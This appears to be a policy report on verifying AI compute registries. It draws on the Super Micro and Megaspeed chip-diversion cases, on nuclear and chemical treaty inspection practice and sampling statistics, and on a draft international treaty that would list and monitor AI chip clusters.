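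None of this tests whether the machines run. A replica can't start up, report the identity of its chips or finish a calculation. An inspector wouldn't have to test every server, and would learn more by having five plugged in one after another and running a short test job on each than by counting thousands of boxes. An eight-chip H100 server needs only about as much power as a home charger for an electric car. The inspector, not the host, has to choose the servers. Treaty inspectors have worked for decades on the problem of how many items to sample.

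The warehouse location should also have raised questions, because customers rarely buy AI servers to store them. There can be an innocent reason, such as a new data hall that is late or waiting for its grid connection. But by the cost estimate used earlier for Malaysia, $2.5 billion of servers would need roughly 96 megawatts, more than three times the capacity of Millrace. Before travelling, an official could have asked Company-1 where it had that much power available and checked the answer with the electricity supplier.

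A compute registry has an advantage over BIS here. An export officer may have to accept stored goods as properly accounted for, but a registry entry marked "operating" is wrong if the servers are in boxes, even if they are all genuine. To support a false entry, an operator would have to fake a working data centre, including its power draw and heat, which is much harder than filling a warehouse.

The case is still open, although Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. His sentencing is set for 8 September 2027, and Chang has not appeared in court, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw denies the charges. Sun's plea makes the prosecutors' account more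 credible, but it proves nothing against Liaw or Chang.

Super Micro is not a defendant. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote that the individuals had deceived the company as well, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). After an independent review in August 2026, the company said its current senior managers had not known of the alleged scheme.

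### Megaspeed: many visits and no agreed count

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that split from a Chinese gaming business in 2023 and soon bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced chips for data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. American officials suspect that some of the chips went to China. Megaspeed says it operates lawfully and complies with US export controls, and US authorities had announced no charges against it by the end of November 2026.

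In the first known visit, in September 2024, a BIS official went to a data centre in Malaysia used by Megaspeed's local subsidiary, Speedmatrix. UDN's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？*, a Taiwanese summary of a New York Times investigation, says that some of the chips were still in boxes. An Arabic summary of the same investigation, *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, says the Americans feared that the company could send boxed equipment elsewhere after the inspection, and suspected that some chips had already gone, but had no conclusive proof.

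Boxes are weak evidence, since every new data centre has them at some stage. The natural way to resolve the doubt is to record the serial numbers and return after three months to check whether those machines are in racks and running. It isn't publicly known whether BIS did so. Meanwhile, Speedmatrix continued importing, and received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology between June 2024 and June 2025, according to trade records cited in The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*.

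In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. On 24 June BIS agents, with Singaporean law enforcement, carried out a post-shipment check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The same month, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list.

It is unclear what the agents could have seen in June. The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* quotes the US government describing an "on-site, in-person, end-use check at Megaspeed", but that description doesn't name the site. Singapore's home ministry says the servers under investigation had passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia, and the New York Times found the company's Singapore office almost empty. If the check took place at that office, the agents could have questioned executives and read documents, but they couldn't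 have inspected the servers, which were in another country.

Nvidia made its own visits and said in mid-November 2025 that they had confirmed that the GPUs shipped to Megaspeed "are where they are supposed to be". A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of the products and would visit again. Crypto News Navigator, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says that Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand newer Blackwell GPUs in Megaspeed's data centres. An Nvidia official said that the company had also inspected separate warehouses and that the hardware had not gone to China. The official would not say whether the number of GPUs in storage matched the number missing from the data centres.

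The visits needed to establish the total number of chips. Each visit may have found everything the host had declared, but the total could still fall short of what Megaspeed had bought. On 9 November 2026, Bloomberg reported a gap of about 50,000 chips between deliveries to Megaspeed and the account Nvidia had given American officials, according to LB.ua's *Bloomberg* (2026). At Millrace's power per chip, 50,000 running B200s would need about 104 megawatts of IT power, which would make them hard to overlook. But the gap doesn't show that anyone smuggled chips. The two totals may have different cut-off dates or treat stored chips differently, and Thairath Online notes that Bloomberg's earlier investigation had found no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China.

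In February 2026 the operator Bridge Data Centres told its lenders that it had given another customer 68.4 megawatts earmarked for Megaspeed at a Malaysian site. That could have powered about 33,000 B200s if the figure refers to IT power. Megaspeed may have stopped needing the space after Nvidia cut it off, but an official keeping a register would still want to know whether any chips had already arrived for that hall and, if so, where they went.

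### Who had cleared the company?

On 23 December 2025 Megaspeed said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had made several on-site inspections and reviews over the previous six months and had found no evidence of illegal activity. The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* reports that the ministry disputed this on 13 November 2026, saying that it had never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix and that its visits were routine monitoring. The ministry had begun working with customs to find out whether any of the chips had left the country.

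Malaysian officials would have struggled to clear the company. Speedmatrix rents space in other companies' data centres and brings in its own servers. Malaysia requires no permit to import AI chips, so an inspector could count the chips in a hall but had no official record of how many should be there. Malaysia has required a permit to export the chips since July 2025, but this helps only if exporters apply for one.

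An authority can prevent some of this confusion by giving the operator a dated certificate that lists what the inspectors tested. A statement such as "On 4 May we counted 9,800 GPUs in Hall 2 and ran 40 of them" is much harder to present as proof that the whole site complies than "the ministry visited our site".

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments issued a joint statement about Megaspeed, partly to correct what they called inaccurate reporting. They said that Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and that the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation after the June 2025 check. *The Megaspeed Investigation* (The Legal 500, 2026) reports that the statement named no charges, legal provisions or items. The statement therefore confirms the sequence of events but not whether the chips were there.

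Singapore's police opened their own investigation in February 2025 to find out whether servers declared for Malaysia had gone somewhere else. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* reports that the police could not rely on the companies' declarations and needed records from the supplier and the destination countries. Super Micro, which had supplied servers, gave "limited cooperation", and the American authorities gave little help despite repeated requests.

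The two governments had also been slow to share information. Singapore says it first learned of US interest in Megaspeed on the day of the June 2025 check, but The New York Times had reported that US officials told Singapore of their concerns after the September 2024 visit. Whichever account is right, the two governments evidently had no shared file on the company.

On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies, including Speedmatrix, to its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send them American goods, which BIS will refuse by default. In the rule, BIS cites a "significant risk" of diversion but doesn't say that any diversion occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). The listing came 26 months after an official saw the boxes in Malaysia and 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed.

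The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) quotes a senator who asked why the blacklisting took so long. Criminal investigators may have had reasons to wait. But two years is far too long for a registry to leave a doubtful entry marked "operating", and a registry can suspend an entry temporarily without proof of a crime.

### A serial number in a loan file

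Perhaps the most precise public evidence in this affair came from a loan filing. In November 2026 Bloomberg's reporters found that a Chinese company had offered a rack of 72 Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre as security for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million). The filing gave the rack's serial number. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* recounts that the reporters entered the number in a public warranty database, which listed the manufacturer as Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company.

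Gigabyte then traced the rack to a Malaysian customer that had received it legally as a sample in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). The customer had signed an agreement not to resell it to restricted destinations. Gigabyte did not name the customer and has asked it for an explanation. The data centre has ties to Megaspeed, but Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed sent any equipment there.

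The borrower had a reason to describe the rack accurately because the bank was lending against it. Operators create similar records when they insure equipment or claim on a warranty. If the Malaysian customer had declared the rack in a register, an official who came across the same serial number in Shanghai would have known which entry was out of date. A serial number in a document doesn't prove that the rack is in Shanghai, and the Super Micro case shows why a number on a label doesn't either. But when a supplier's records, a declaration and a lender's file give different locations for one machine, an inspector knows to ask about the discrepancy.

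### What a visit to Millrace would prove

A visit is best for confirming that a site exists. An inspector who goes to Dock Road and finds a hall with racks, cables and working cooling can be sure that there is a data centre at Unit 4. The inspector should use the address in the register to get there, not be driven by the host. They should also check that the hall is the declared one, because it is easy to confuse buildings on a campus where they look nearly identical.

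The visit is weaker evidence of who operates the site. The person who lets the inspector in may work for the landlord, a security firm or a tenant such as Speedmatrix. If Corran had sold its hosting contract in June, the same technicians might still be there in July, wearing the same badges. The inspector would need to see the current hosting and power contracts, and could ask Corran's staff to do something only the operator can do, such as opening a locked hall or logging in to the control system.

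The strength of the evidence about chips depends on who supplies the inspector's list of serial numbers. If Corran supplies it, a match shows only that its paperwork agrees with its labels. If Nvidia or the server maker supplies it, Corran has to produce those particular machines. Evidence is stronger still if the machines report their own identities while running, and some proposals would use running chips to confirm their location remotely. If an operator has several sites, inspectors should visit them all on the same day so that it can't move equipment between them. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to make a full inventory of its GPUs. This is the right kind of check, but it is less independent because Megaspeed is paying for it.

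A site visit is weakest as proof of activity, because it covers one day. In December 2025, The Information reported that smugglers had installed Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, dismantled them after they passed inspection by equipment suppliers, and shipped them to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek (Bloomberg, *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says*, 2025). Nvidia said it had seen nothing to substantiate this (Suresh, *Nvidia Denies Claims Of DeepSeek Using Banned Blackwell AI Chips*, 2025). If this happened, the inspectors may have made no mistake, because the chips were there and working when they visited.

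At Millrace, a test job on a sample of servers would show only that those machines work that day. The electricity supplier's readings would cover the months before and after the visit. If the load fell from 20 megawatts to 5 two weeks after the site passed inspection, the registry should send someone back at short notice with the same list of serial numbers.

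## Inspecting declared sites under the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties

Treaty inspectors usually start from an agreed count and leave something behind to monitor what they counted. The officials who visited Megaspeed had no agreed count of its chips and apparently left nothing to monitor them afterwards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states use declared nuclear material peacefully, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants that could help make weapons. Several draft AI treaties borrow from these two systems.

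### A nuclear site's file

Governments, not companies, declare nuclear facilities to the IAEA. The government sends the agency a completed questionnaire describing the facility's location, purpose, capacity and layout, where nuclear material will enter and leave, and how the operator will keep track of it. The original rules normally required the questionnaire 180 days before the first material arrived. Since 1992 the IAEA has asked for it as soon as a government decides to build. In 2025 Iran was still refusing to apply the 1992 deadline, so inspectors might not learn of a new Iranian plant until it was nearly finished.

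Inspectors then compare the building with the submitted design, a step the IAEA calls design information verification. They prefer to start during construction, while they can still see pipes and ducts that concrete will later cover. A pipe missing from the drawings, a second door to a fuel store or a tank far too big for the declared output would need explaining. Inspectors return when the plant is ready to start, at intervals while it runs, after major alterations and after it shuts down.

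An inspector could do much the same at Millrace. If the declared design had cooling and cabling for 21 megawatts of IT equipment and the hall had enough for 40, Corran would have to explain the difference. Replacing a chiller plant takes far longer than replacing servers, so this check would stay valid longer than a count of chips.

Many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and wider access. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) explains what these states must send and when. These states update most of their declarations by 15 May each year and must confirm if nothing has changed. Norway's data centre register lacks this short yearly confirmation.

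Declaring a facility does not mean asking permission to build or operate it. An older set of safeguards rules, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), bars the IAEA from asking a state to stop building or operating a main nuclear facility unless the agency's board explicitly decides otherwise. Inspectors report what they find, and governments decide how to respond.

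Verification depends on access to the sites. After attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors returned and verified the design of many undamaged facilities, according to the IAEA (2025). In November the agency was still asking for access to the damaged facilities and to Iran's enriched uranium. Its detailed file on each damaged site described the buildings as they were before the attacks.

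### Closed-down and decommissioned

The Additional Protocol separately defines a site that has stopped operating and one that can't easily start again. The version for 13 European states is in the Centre for International Law's *1998 Protocol Additional to the Agreement Between the Republic of Austria* (1998). A closed-down facility is one where "operations have been stopped and the nuclear material removed" but which is not yet decommissioned. At a decommissioned facility, "residual structures and equipment essential for its use have been removed or rendered inoperable". The facility must also not store nuclear material, and it "can no longer be used to handle, process or utilize" it.

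A closed-down nuclear facility stays subject to design checks after its nuclear material has been removed, because the material is easier to replace than the facility. A truck can deliver fuel in a day, whereas building a new reactor takes years. Even after a state declares a facility decommissioned, inspectors can visit to confirm it.

North Korea's small reactor at Yongbyon shows why the condition of the equipment matters. North Korea shut the reactor down in 2007 and blew up its cooling tower in front of television cameras in June 2008. It expelled the inspectors in April 2009 and restarted the reactor in 2013 with a different cooling arrangement. The missing tower would have looked like good evidence of closure on a satellite image.

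In a data centre, chips can be replaced faster than the grid connection, transformers and cooling. If Corran switched Millrace off and left the racks in place, the site could restart in hours, so "suspended" would be the right status. If Corran sold the chips and kept everything else, a new tenant could perhaps fill the hall within a few weeks. That is the equivalent of a closed-down facility, and the registry should keep the entry and keep checking it. The registry should list the site as "dismantled" only after someone has confirmed that the heavy electrical and cooling equipment is gone.

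### Seals, cameras and unattended instruments

The IAEA can't station an inspector at every facility, so it uses equipment to monitor sites for much of the time between visits. The IAEA reports that in 2024 its staff carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, an average of two or three per location.

A seal is the simplest device. An inspector counts the items in a container or store, closes it and attaches a seal with a unique identity that is hard to copy. If the seal is intact at the next visit and there is no other way in, the inspector can rely on the old count without opening the container. Electronic seals also log the time of each opening. Breaking a seal is hard to hide, though the seal doesn't physically prevent entry.

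Cameras in tamper-evident cases cover places where people have to work. They take pictures at set intervals, which have to be shorter than the time someone would need to remove an item. Moving a heavy cask of spent fuel by crane is slow, so a picture every few minutes is enough.

Unattended instruments can monitor a reactor's operation at any hour. A radiation detector on the route out of the reactor can count fuel as it leaves, and other instruments track heat output. Inspectors often combine methods. If a camera fails, for example, an intact seal may still show that the material has not been moved since it was counted. If both fail, inspectors have to count the material again.

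Seals and cameras work only while the state tolerates them. In December 2002 North Korea removed seals and disabled cameras at Yongbyon, then expelled the inspectors. The IAEA knew straight away that something had changed but couldn't see what happened next.

Seals would suit stored AI chips better than working ones. The American official who saw boxed chips at Speedmatrix's data centre in September 2024 could have put electronic seals on the crates if the host had agreed. The next visitor would then have known whether and when anyone had opened them. In a working hall, technicians constantly open racks to replace failed parts, so broken seals would mean little. A camera at the loading bay would be more useful, since a full rack of 72 GPUs weighs more than a tonne and is awkward to move. But a person can carry out a few GPUs by hand, so cameras would be much better at detecting the loss of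 a whole rack than the gradual removal of parts.

### Declaring an ordinary chemical plant

The Chemical Weapons Convention is in some ways a closer match for data centres, because most of its declared sites are private commercial plants. It sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with almost no peaceful uses, including nerve agents, while Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk.

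States must also declare "other chemical production facilities", which make organic chemicals that aren't in any schedule. These plants matter because their equipment is versatile (UK government, 2016). A plant that makes a harmless product this year might be able to make something else next year, just as a data centre can switch from inference to training.

The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) describes how British officials contact about 350 organisations a year, compile their answers and send the OPCW a national declaration. An ordinary plant is subject to verification if it makes more than 200 tonnes of the relevant chemicals a year, or 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.

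States must declare past activity, including the update to the list of ordinary plants, within 90 days of the end of the year. They also declare in advance what they expect to make at sites that handle scheduled chemicals. The number of British organisations declaring ordinary plants fell from 153 in 1998 to 66 in 2025.

A plant qualifies by what it made the previous year, so it can drop off the list without anyone revoking its listing. A compute registry could similarly list sites by the energy they used the previous year. The drawback is that a site can stay listed for over a year after it closes. If a plant made 500 tonnes in 2025 and closed in January 2026, its government would correctly declare it in March 2026 and might not remove it until March 2027. Until then, inspectors could arrive at a closed plant even though everyone had followed the rules.

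Many governments submit their annual declarations to the OPCW late. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 72 states that met the deadline of 31 March 2026. Six of them filed "nil declarations", which let the OPCW distinguish states with nothing to declare from states that failed to file. The previous year, 76 states were on time, and the total had reached 101 a year after the deadline. Kuwait submitted that year's declaration on 30 March 2026, 364 days late.

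The states with most of the plants do report, though. In its report on 2024, the OPCW (2025) calculates that states had updated the entries for 99.5% of ordinary plants. By comparison, the first round of reporting to the EU's data centre database covered about 35% of the estimated sites. But the OPCW has had since 1997 to get governments used to reporting, and its percentage covers only plants already on its list.

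### Choosing which plants to visit

At the end of 2024 the OPCW listed 5,502 declarable facilities, of which 5,072 were above the threshold for inspection. Inspectors visited 200 of them that year.

| Type of facility | Declarable | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Share inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 39% |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 18% |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 3% |
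| Other chemical production | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 3% |
| Total | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 | 4% |

The OPCW concentrates its visits on the most dangerous chemicals. It chooses Schedule 2 plants according to the risk of each site, and Schedule 3 and ordinary plants at random. In the random selection, a plant is less likely to be picked if inspectors have already been there for another reason. At the 2024 rate, inspectors would visit an ordinary plant about once every 32 years on average.

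The number of inspections has not returned to its pre-pandemic level. It was 241 a year from 2015 to 2019, then fell to about 80. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports 200 inspections in 39 states in 2025 and plans for 210 in 2026. The director-general warned that poor security and rising travel costs might prevent the OPCW from meeting the 2026 target.

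Inspectors have to announce their visits. India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention gives the minimum notice as 24 hours for a Schedule 1 facility, 48 for Schedule 2, and 120 for Schedule 3 and ordinary plants. Five days is long enough for a determined operator to move many server racks, though not a chemical plant. The nuclear Additional Protocol allows as little as two hours' notice when inspectors are already on a site and want to see another building there. That would be a better model for data centres, though it would help only once the inspectors had arrived.

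### Three plants that should not have been inspected

In 2024 OPCW inspectors travelled to three ordinary chemical plants that had seemed inspectable only because of errors in their declarations. The OPCW's annual report does not specify the errors. A plant could, for example, have made less than its declared tonnage, or made a product that didn't count.

The report also doesn't say how the three entries were corrected. States own their declarations, so the government usually corrects a mistake by amending its declaration or fixing the list in its next annual update. A compute registry should publish more than this, including the reason for each correction, so that officials could see whether mistakes came from a confusing form, a careless operator or deliberate misreporting.

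Declaration errors that waste a whole inspection trip seem to be rare, but incomplete declarations are common. After 108 of the 200 inspections, inspectors recommended that states add information to their declarations. Another 11 inspections raised issues that needed further attention.

The three wasted visits may also have used around 25 inspector-days, since inspections of ordinary plants took 1,141 inspector-days in 2024, or about eight per inspection. Data centre registry staff could avoid some wasted trips by comparing every entry with electricity data before choosing which sites to visit. They shouldn't phone the operators of the chosen sites to check, because that would give the operators extra warning.

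Because the OPCW picks ordinary plants at random, its results can be used to estimate errors among the plants it didn't visit. It found three errors in 137 visits, or about 2%. At that rate, roughly 97 of the 4,441 inspectable plants would be on the list by mistake. The estimate is loose because it rests on only three cases, and a 95% interval runs from about 20 to 280 plants. It also treats every plant as equally likely to be chosen, which isn't quite true. The American export-control checks can't support even a rough estimate of this kind because they aren't random.

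### What a random sample can find

Suppose a register lists 100 data centres, five of the entries are false, and inspectors visit 20 sites chosen at random. They miss all the false entries only if all 20 visits go to the 95 genuine sites. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n, the chance of visiting at least one false site is:

1 − C(95, 20) ÷ C(100, 20) = 1 − 0.319 ≈ 68%

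That assumes an inspector always recognises a false site on arrival. The alleged replicas in the Super Micro case are a reason to doubt it. Each false entry has a 20% chance of a visit. If a visit exposes a false site only half the time, each entry's chance of discovery is 10%, and the chance of finding at least one of the five falls to about 41%.

An authority could make up for inspectors missing false entries by visiting more sites. For a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry, inspectors would need to visit 45 of the 100 sites if they always recognise false entries, and 90 if they recognise them only half the time. Adding a short test job or a check of the hosting contract to each visit would probably cost far less than 45 extra visits.

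Random visits are poor at finding a single false entry. If one of 100 entries is false, 20 random visits have a 20% chance of including that site, even if inspectors catch every false entry at the sites they visit. Drawing a new random 20 each year raises the chance to 67% over five years. An authority should therefore use most of its visits on sites with suspicious electricity readings or missing paperwork and keep some for a random draw. The random visits would show how common errors are, and no operator could be sure of avoiding a visit.

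The same formula applies to racks inside a building. If Corran has replaced 14 of Millrace's 140 racks with dummies, an inspector who tests 26 racks at random has a 95% chance of including at least one dummy. The chance falls to 19% if Corran has replaced only one rack. The inspector therefore has to decide how large a loss would matter before choosing how many racks to test.

The IAEA bases that decision on a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that could be enough for one bomb. For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency also sets a goal for how quickly it should detect that material is missing. In July 2025, it reminded Iran that this goal was one month for one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium (IAEA, 2025).

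A compute registry also needs both numbers. Under the reporting thresholds in the 2023 US executive order, a cluster just large enough to be reportable could train a reportable model in about a month. If an operator diverted that many chips the day after an annual inspection, the training run could finish about eleven months before the next one.

Inspectors can't find undeclared sites by visiting declared ones. To help find them, the chemical treaty allows challenge inspections, in which one state requests a short-notice visit anywhere in another. The inspected state can't refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's executive council can block the request. By late 2025, inspectors had made 4,891 routine industry visits, but no state had requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*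 (2025). Publicly accusing another government seems to have serious political consequences. An authority that wants to find undeclared data centres shouldn't rely on inspections that require an accusation.

### How far the comparison with chips holds

An agency similar in size to the IAEA could plausibly visit every large data centre each year. The IAEA already visits over 1,300 locations, which is about the top of the range that *How to Catch a GPU* gives for the number of large data centres worldwide. Chips are also easier to count than nuclear material, because each chip is a single object with a serial number, while much nuclear material is powder, liquid or gas inside pipes.

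Inspections are harder when people can move the items to be inspected, as the OPCW recently found in Syria. In August 2025, chemical weapons experts who had worked for the former Assad government told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The area was unsafe, so the OPCW and the new Syrian authorities postponed the visit, and the OPCW advised the authorities to leave the cylinders in place. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials first said they didn't know where the cylinders were. The next day, they said that someone had removed them on 24 December and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard. At the scrapyard, the inspectors saw parts that may have come from the cylinders.

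The inspectors had the right address and knew how many cylinders to expect, but they couldn't establish what had happened to the cylinders. Chips are worth far more than gas cylinders, so whoever removed chips from a site would have a buyer in mind and no reason to leave parts behind. If an authority receives a credible report of a stock of undeclared chips, it needs to get someone to the site within days, or at least have the local police guard it.

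Shipment records can help to trace goods, but the sender's and receiver's records often disagree. Exporting and importing states both report their trade in certain chemicals to the OPCW. Of 807 transfers above the reporting threshold in the declarations for 2023, 567 (70%) showed discrepancies. Most probably have innocent causes, such as a shipment that left in December and arrived in January. An authority comparing chip sellers' records with data centres' inventories should expect many harmless mismatches at first, and should ask both sides to report serial numbers so that it can resolve them.

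Ownership is another difference. Under both treaties the government is responsible for everything it has declared, and a chemical plant usually has one operator who can give inspectors access to all of it. In a shared data centre, the operator may not have the right to open a tenant's cage. A compute treaty would have to make governments guarantee access to the whole building, whoever owned the equipment. Otherwise, an inspector could verify Corran's racks but not the tenant's.

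Chips also leave no physical trace of what they did. By contrast, IAEA inspectors can wipe a surface with a cloth and find uranium particles years after the work stopped. They found signs of undeclared material this way at sites Iran had cleaned up. A sample that OPCW inspectors took at an undeclared Syrian location in August 2025 still contained a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown products.

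An empty server hall holds no comparable physical trace of past computing. If 10,000 GPUs ran there until March and were removed in April, a swab taken in May would not reveal them. The best evidence would be the electricity supplier's meter readings, along with delivery notes, network logs and repair records. Companies routinely delete logs and paperwork after a few months or years, so a registry would have to require operators and suppliers to keep them for at least as long as inspectors might need them.

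## Proposed international agreements that would list AI chip clusters

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out what a treaty on AI chips would require governments to declare. The institute wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every intellectual task. Under the draft, any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity would go on an international list. The list would include Millrace, which has about 1,600 times that capacity.

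### Declared and undeclared computing

Baker and colleagues split verification into two jobs. Inspectors check that the computing a government has declared follows the rules, and they check that it hasn't left any large-scale computing out. Each job raises two questions:

- **Did the declared work happen as described?** Corran might say that Millrace spent June answering customers' questions when it actually trained a model.
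- **Does the declared work follow the rules?** Corran might describe a training run truthfully even though the run exceeded an agreed limit.
- **Did the declared chips do anything else?** Millrace might have run a second job that Corran didn't mention.
- **Are there other chips?** Corran might have another hall that isn't on the list.

A facility register is most useful for the last question, because officials can compare it with chip sales and electricity records. It also helps with the third by showing how much computing there is to account for. In a 30-day month, Millrace's 10,080 chips supply about 7.26 million chip-hours. If Corran's declared work adds up to 6.5 million, the remaining chip-hours could have run about 1,050 chips all month. But if the hall really held 12,000 chips, Corran could run the extra 1,920 full-time without creating a discrepancy in its accounts.

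For the first two questions, inspectors can use the register only to find the sites. They would also need evidence about the software, which they could get, for example, by re-running part of a declared job to see whether it gives the same result.

A government that wants to cheat will choose whichever violation is hardest to detect. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching misuse at a declared site but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden one, a government that wanted to cheat would use a hidden site and be caught about 30% of the time, and a good register of known sites would do little to change that.

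### Which checks could start now

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each meant to answer all four questions on its own.

| Layer | How it works | Can it be used with existing equipment? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips sign a record of the work they did | Only if the features already in the chips prove secure |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips | Partly; the strongest versions need redesigned network hardware |
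| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how much computing took place | Yes in principle, but the methods are unfinished |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can safely report violations | Yes |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Yes |
| National intelligence | Governments spy on each other | Yes |

The three layers that rely on people could start soonest, but nobody knows how well they would work. A secret project might involve only a few loyal staff. Meta's paper on its Llama 3 model listed 529 contributors and OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287, but AI may mean that such projects need fewer people.

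The layers that rely on chips and sensors would take longer. If the security features in current chips proved inadequate, governments might have to replace millions of those chips. Four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Listing and counting chips is much easier than finding out what they are being used for. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of a registry of chip owners and locations as "high" and think it would take less than a year. They give the same rating and time estimate for having inspectors check chips' identities and count them. They also rate joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre as "high", but think it would take up to two years. Data centres already have security cameras, so the main change would be to give international inspectors access to those cameras or let them install their own.

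For these ratings, Scher and Thiergart assume that governments badly want an agreement. They compare this political will to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, but worldwide. The ratings aren't independent support for the draft treaty, since Scher helped write both.

### Why the threshold is 16 chips

The draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban's threshold is a hundredth of the reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order, and between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025.

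The draft's authors chose the cluster size to fit these limits. They assume that a training run achieves half of an H100's rated 8-bit speed:

16 × 1,979 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second

At that speed, 16 chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. An owner just under the threshold could therefore train a small model unnoticed, but training a prohibited one would take years.

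Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists but many universities and small companies. Two eight-chip H100 servers are exactly at the threshold and would not be listed, but a third in the same building would put the owner on the list. A single server with eight B200s would exceed the threshold. By comparison, the threshold in the American remote-access rule of November 2026 is 758 H100s.

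Even this threshold might not stay low enough. The draft cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. To offer the same protection after two years, the threshold would have to fall from 16 H100s to fewer than two. This is one reason the draft would also ban research into better training methods. If that ban failed, officials would eventually have to register ordinary consumer computers, which the draft calls undesirable and perhaps impossible.

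In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower the threshold immediately for an initial 30 days. If it fell to eight H100 chips, anyone with two eight-chip H100 servers would have an unregistered cluster. The draft doesn't set a deadline for declaring these newly covered clusters.

### From first declaration to monitored sites

Each government would have 120 days after the treaty takes effect to find its clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register. The register would list the chips' location, type and quantity, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Governments would then submit an updated register at least every 90 days.

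The draft's timetable seems to assume that governments won't fully meet the first deadline. Clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents would be under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the rest would take about two years. Most chips are in a few large clusters, so the register would cover most of the world's AI computing capacity long before it covered most of the clusters.

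Large data centres could generally stay where they are if inspectors could secure and monitor them. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move. A university with three H100 servers, for example, would still own them but would send them to a monitored hall and use them over the internet.

Governments would also try to keep AI chips in separate buildings from ordinary computers. That would solve a problem with Malaysia's plan, in which ordinary servers' electricity use could hide missing GPUs. But many data centres mix the two, and the paper concedes that separating them might be more trouble than monitoring both.

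Inspectors would monitor the declared sites continuously. The draft allows for resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and re-runs of declared work. Inspectors could also restrict the network. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones between them. The pods could still answer users' questions in text, but couldn't efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors could check the cables and switches without reading any of the operator's code.

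### Chips that move, break or stand idle

A government would have to give 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips, even within the country. The technical body would have to approve the move, and inspectors could watch it. The body would normally approve sales between member countries but not sales to non-members. If Corran replaced its B200s with H100s, the register could therefore show the swap almost immediately.

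Broken and surplus chips would count as working until the technical body had certified their destruction. This would prevent an operator from writing off 1,000 good chips as faulty and selling them, but it would create a lot of paperwork. At an invented failure rate of 5% a year, Corran would have to store about ten of Millrace's dead chips each week for supervised destruction. Their replacements would presumably need 14 days' notice too, because the draft sets no minimum quantity for a transfer. A sensible annex would let operators keep a declared stock of spares on site.

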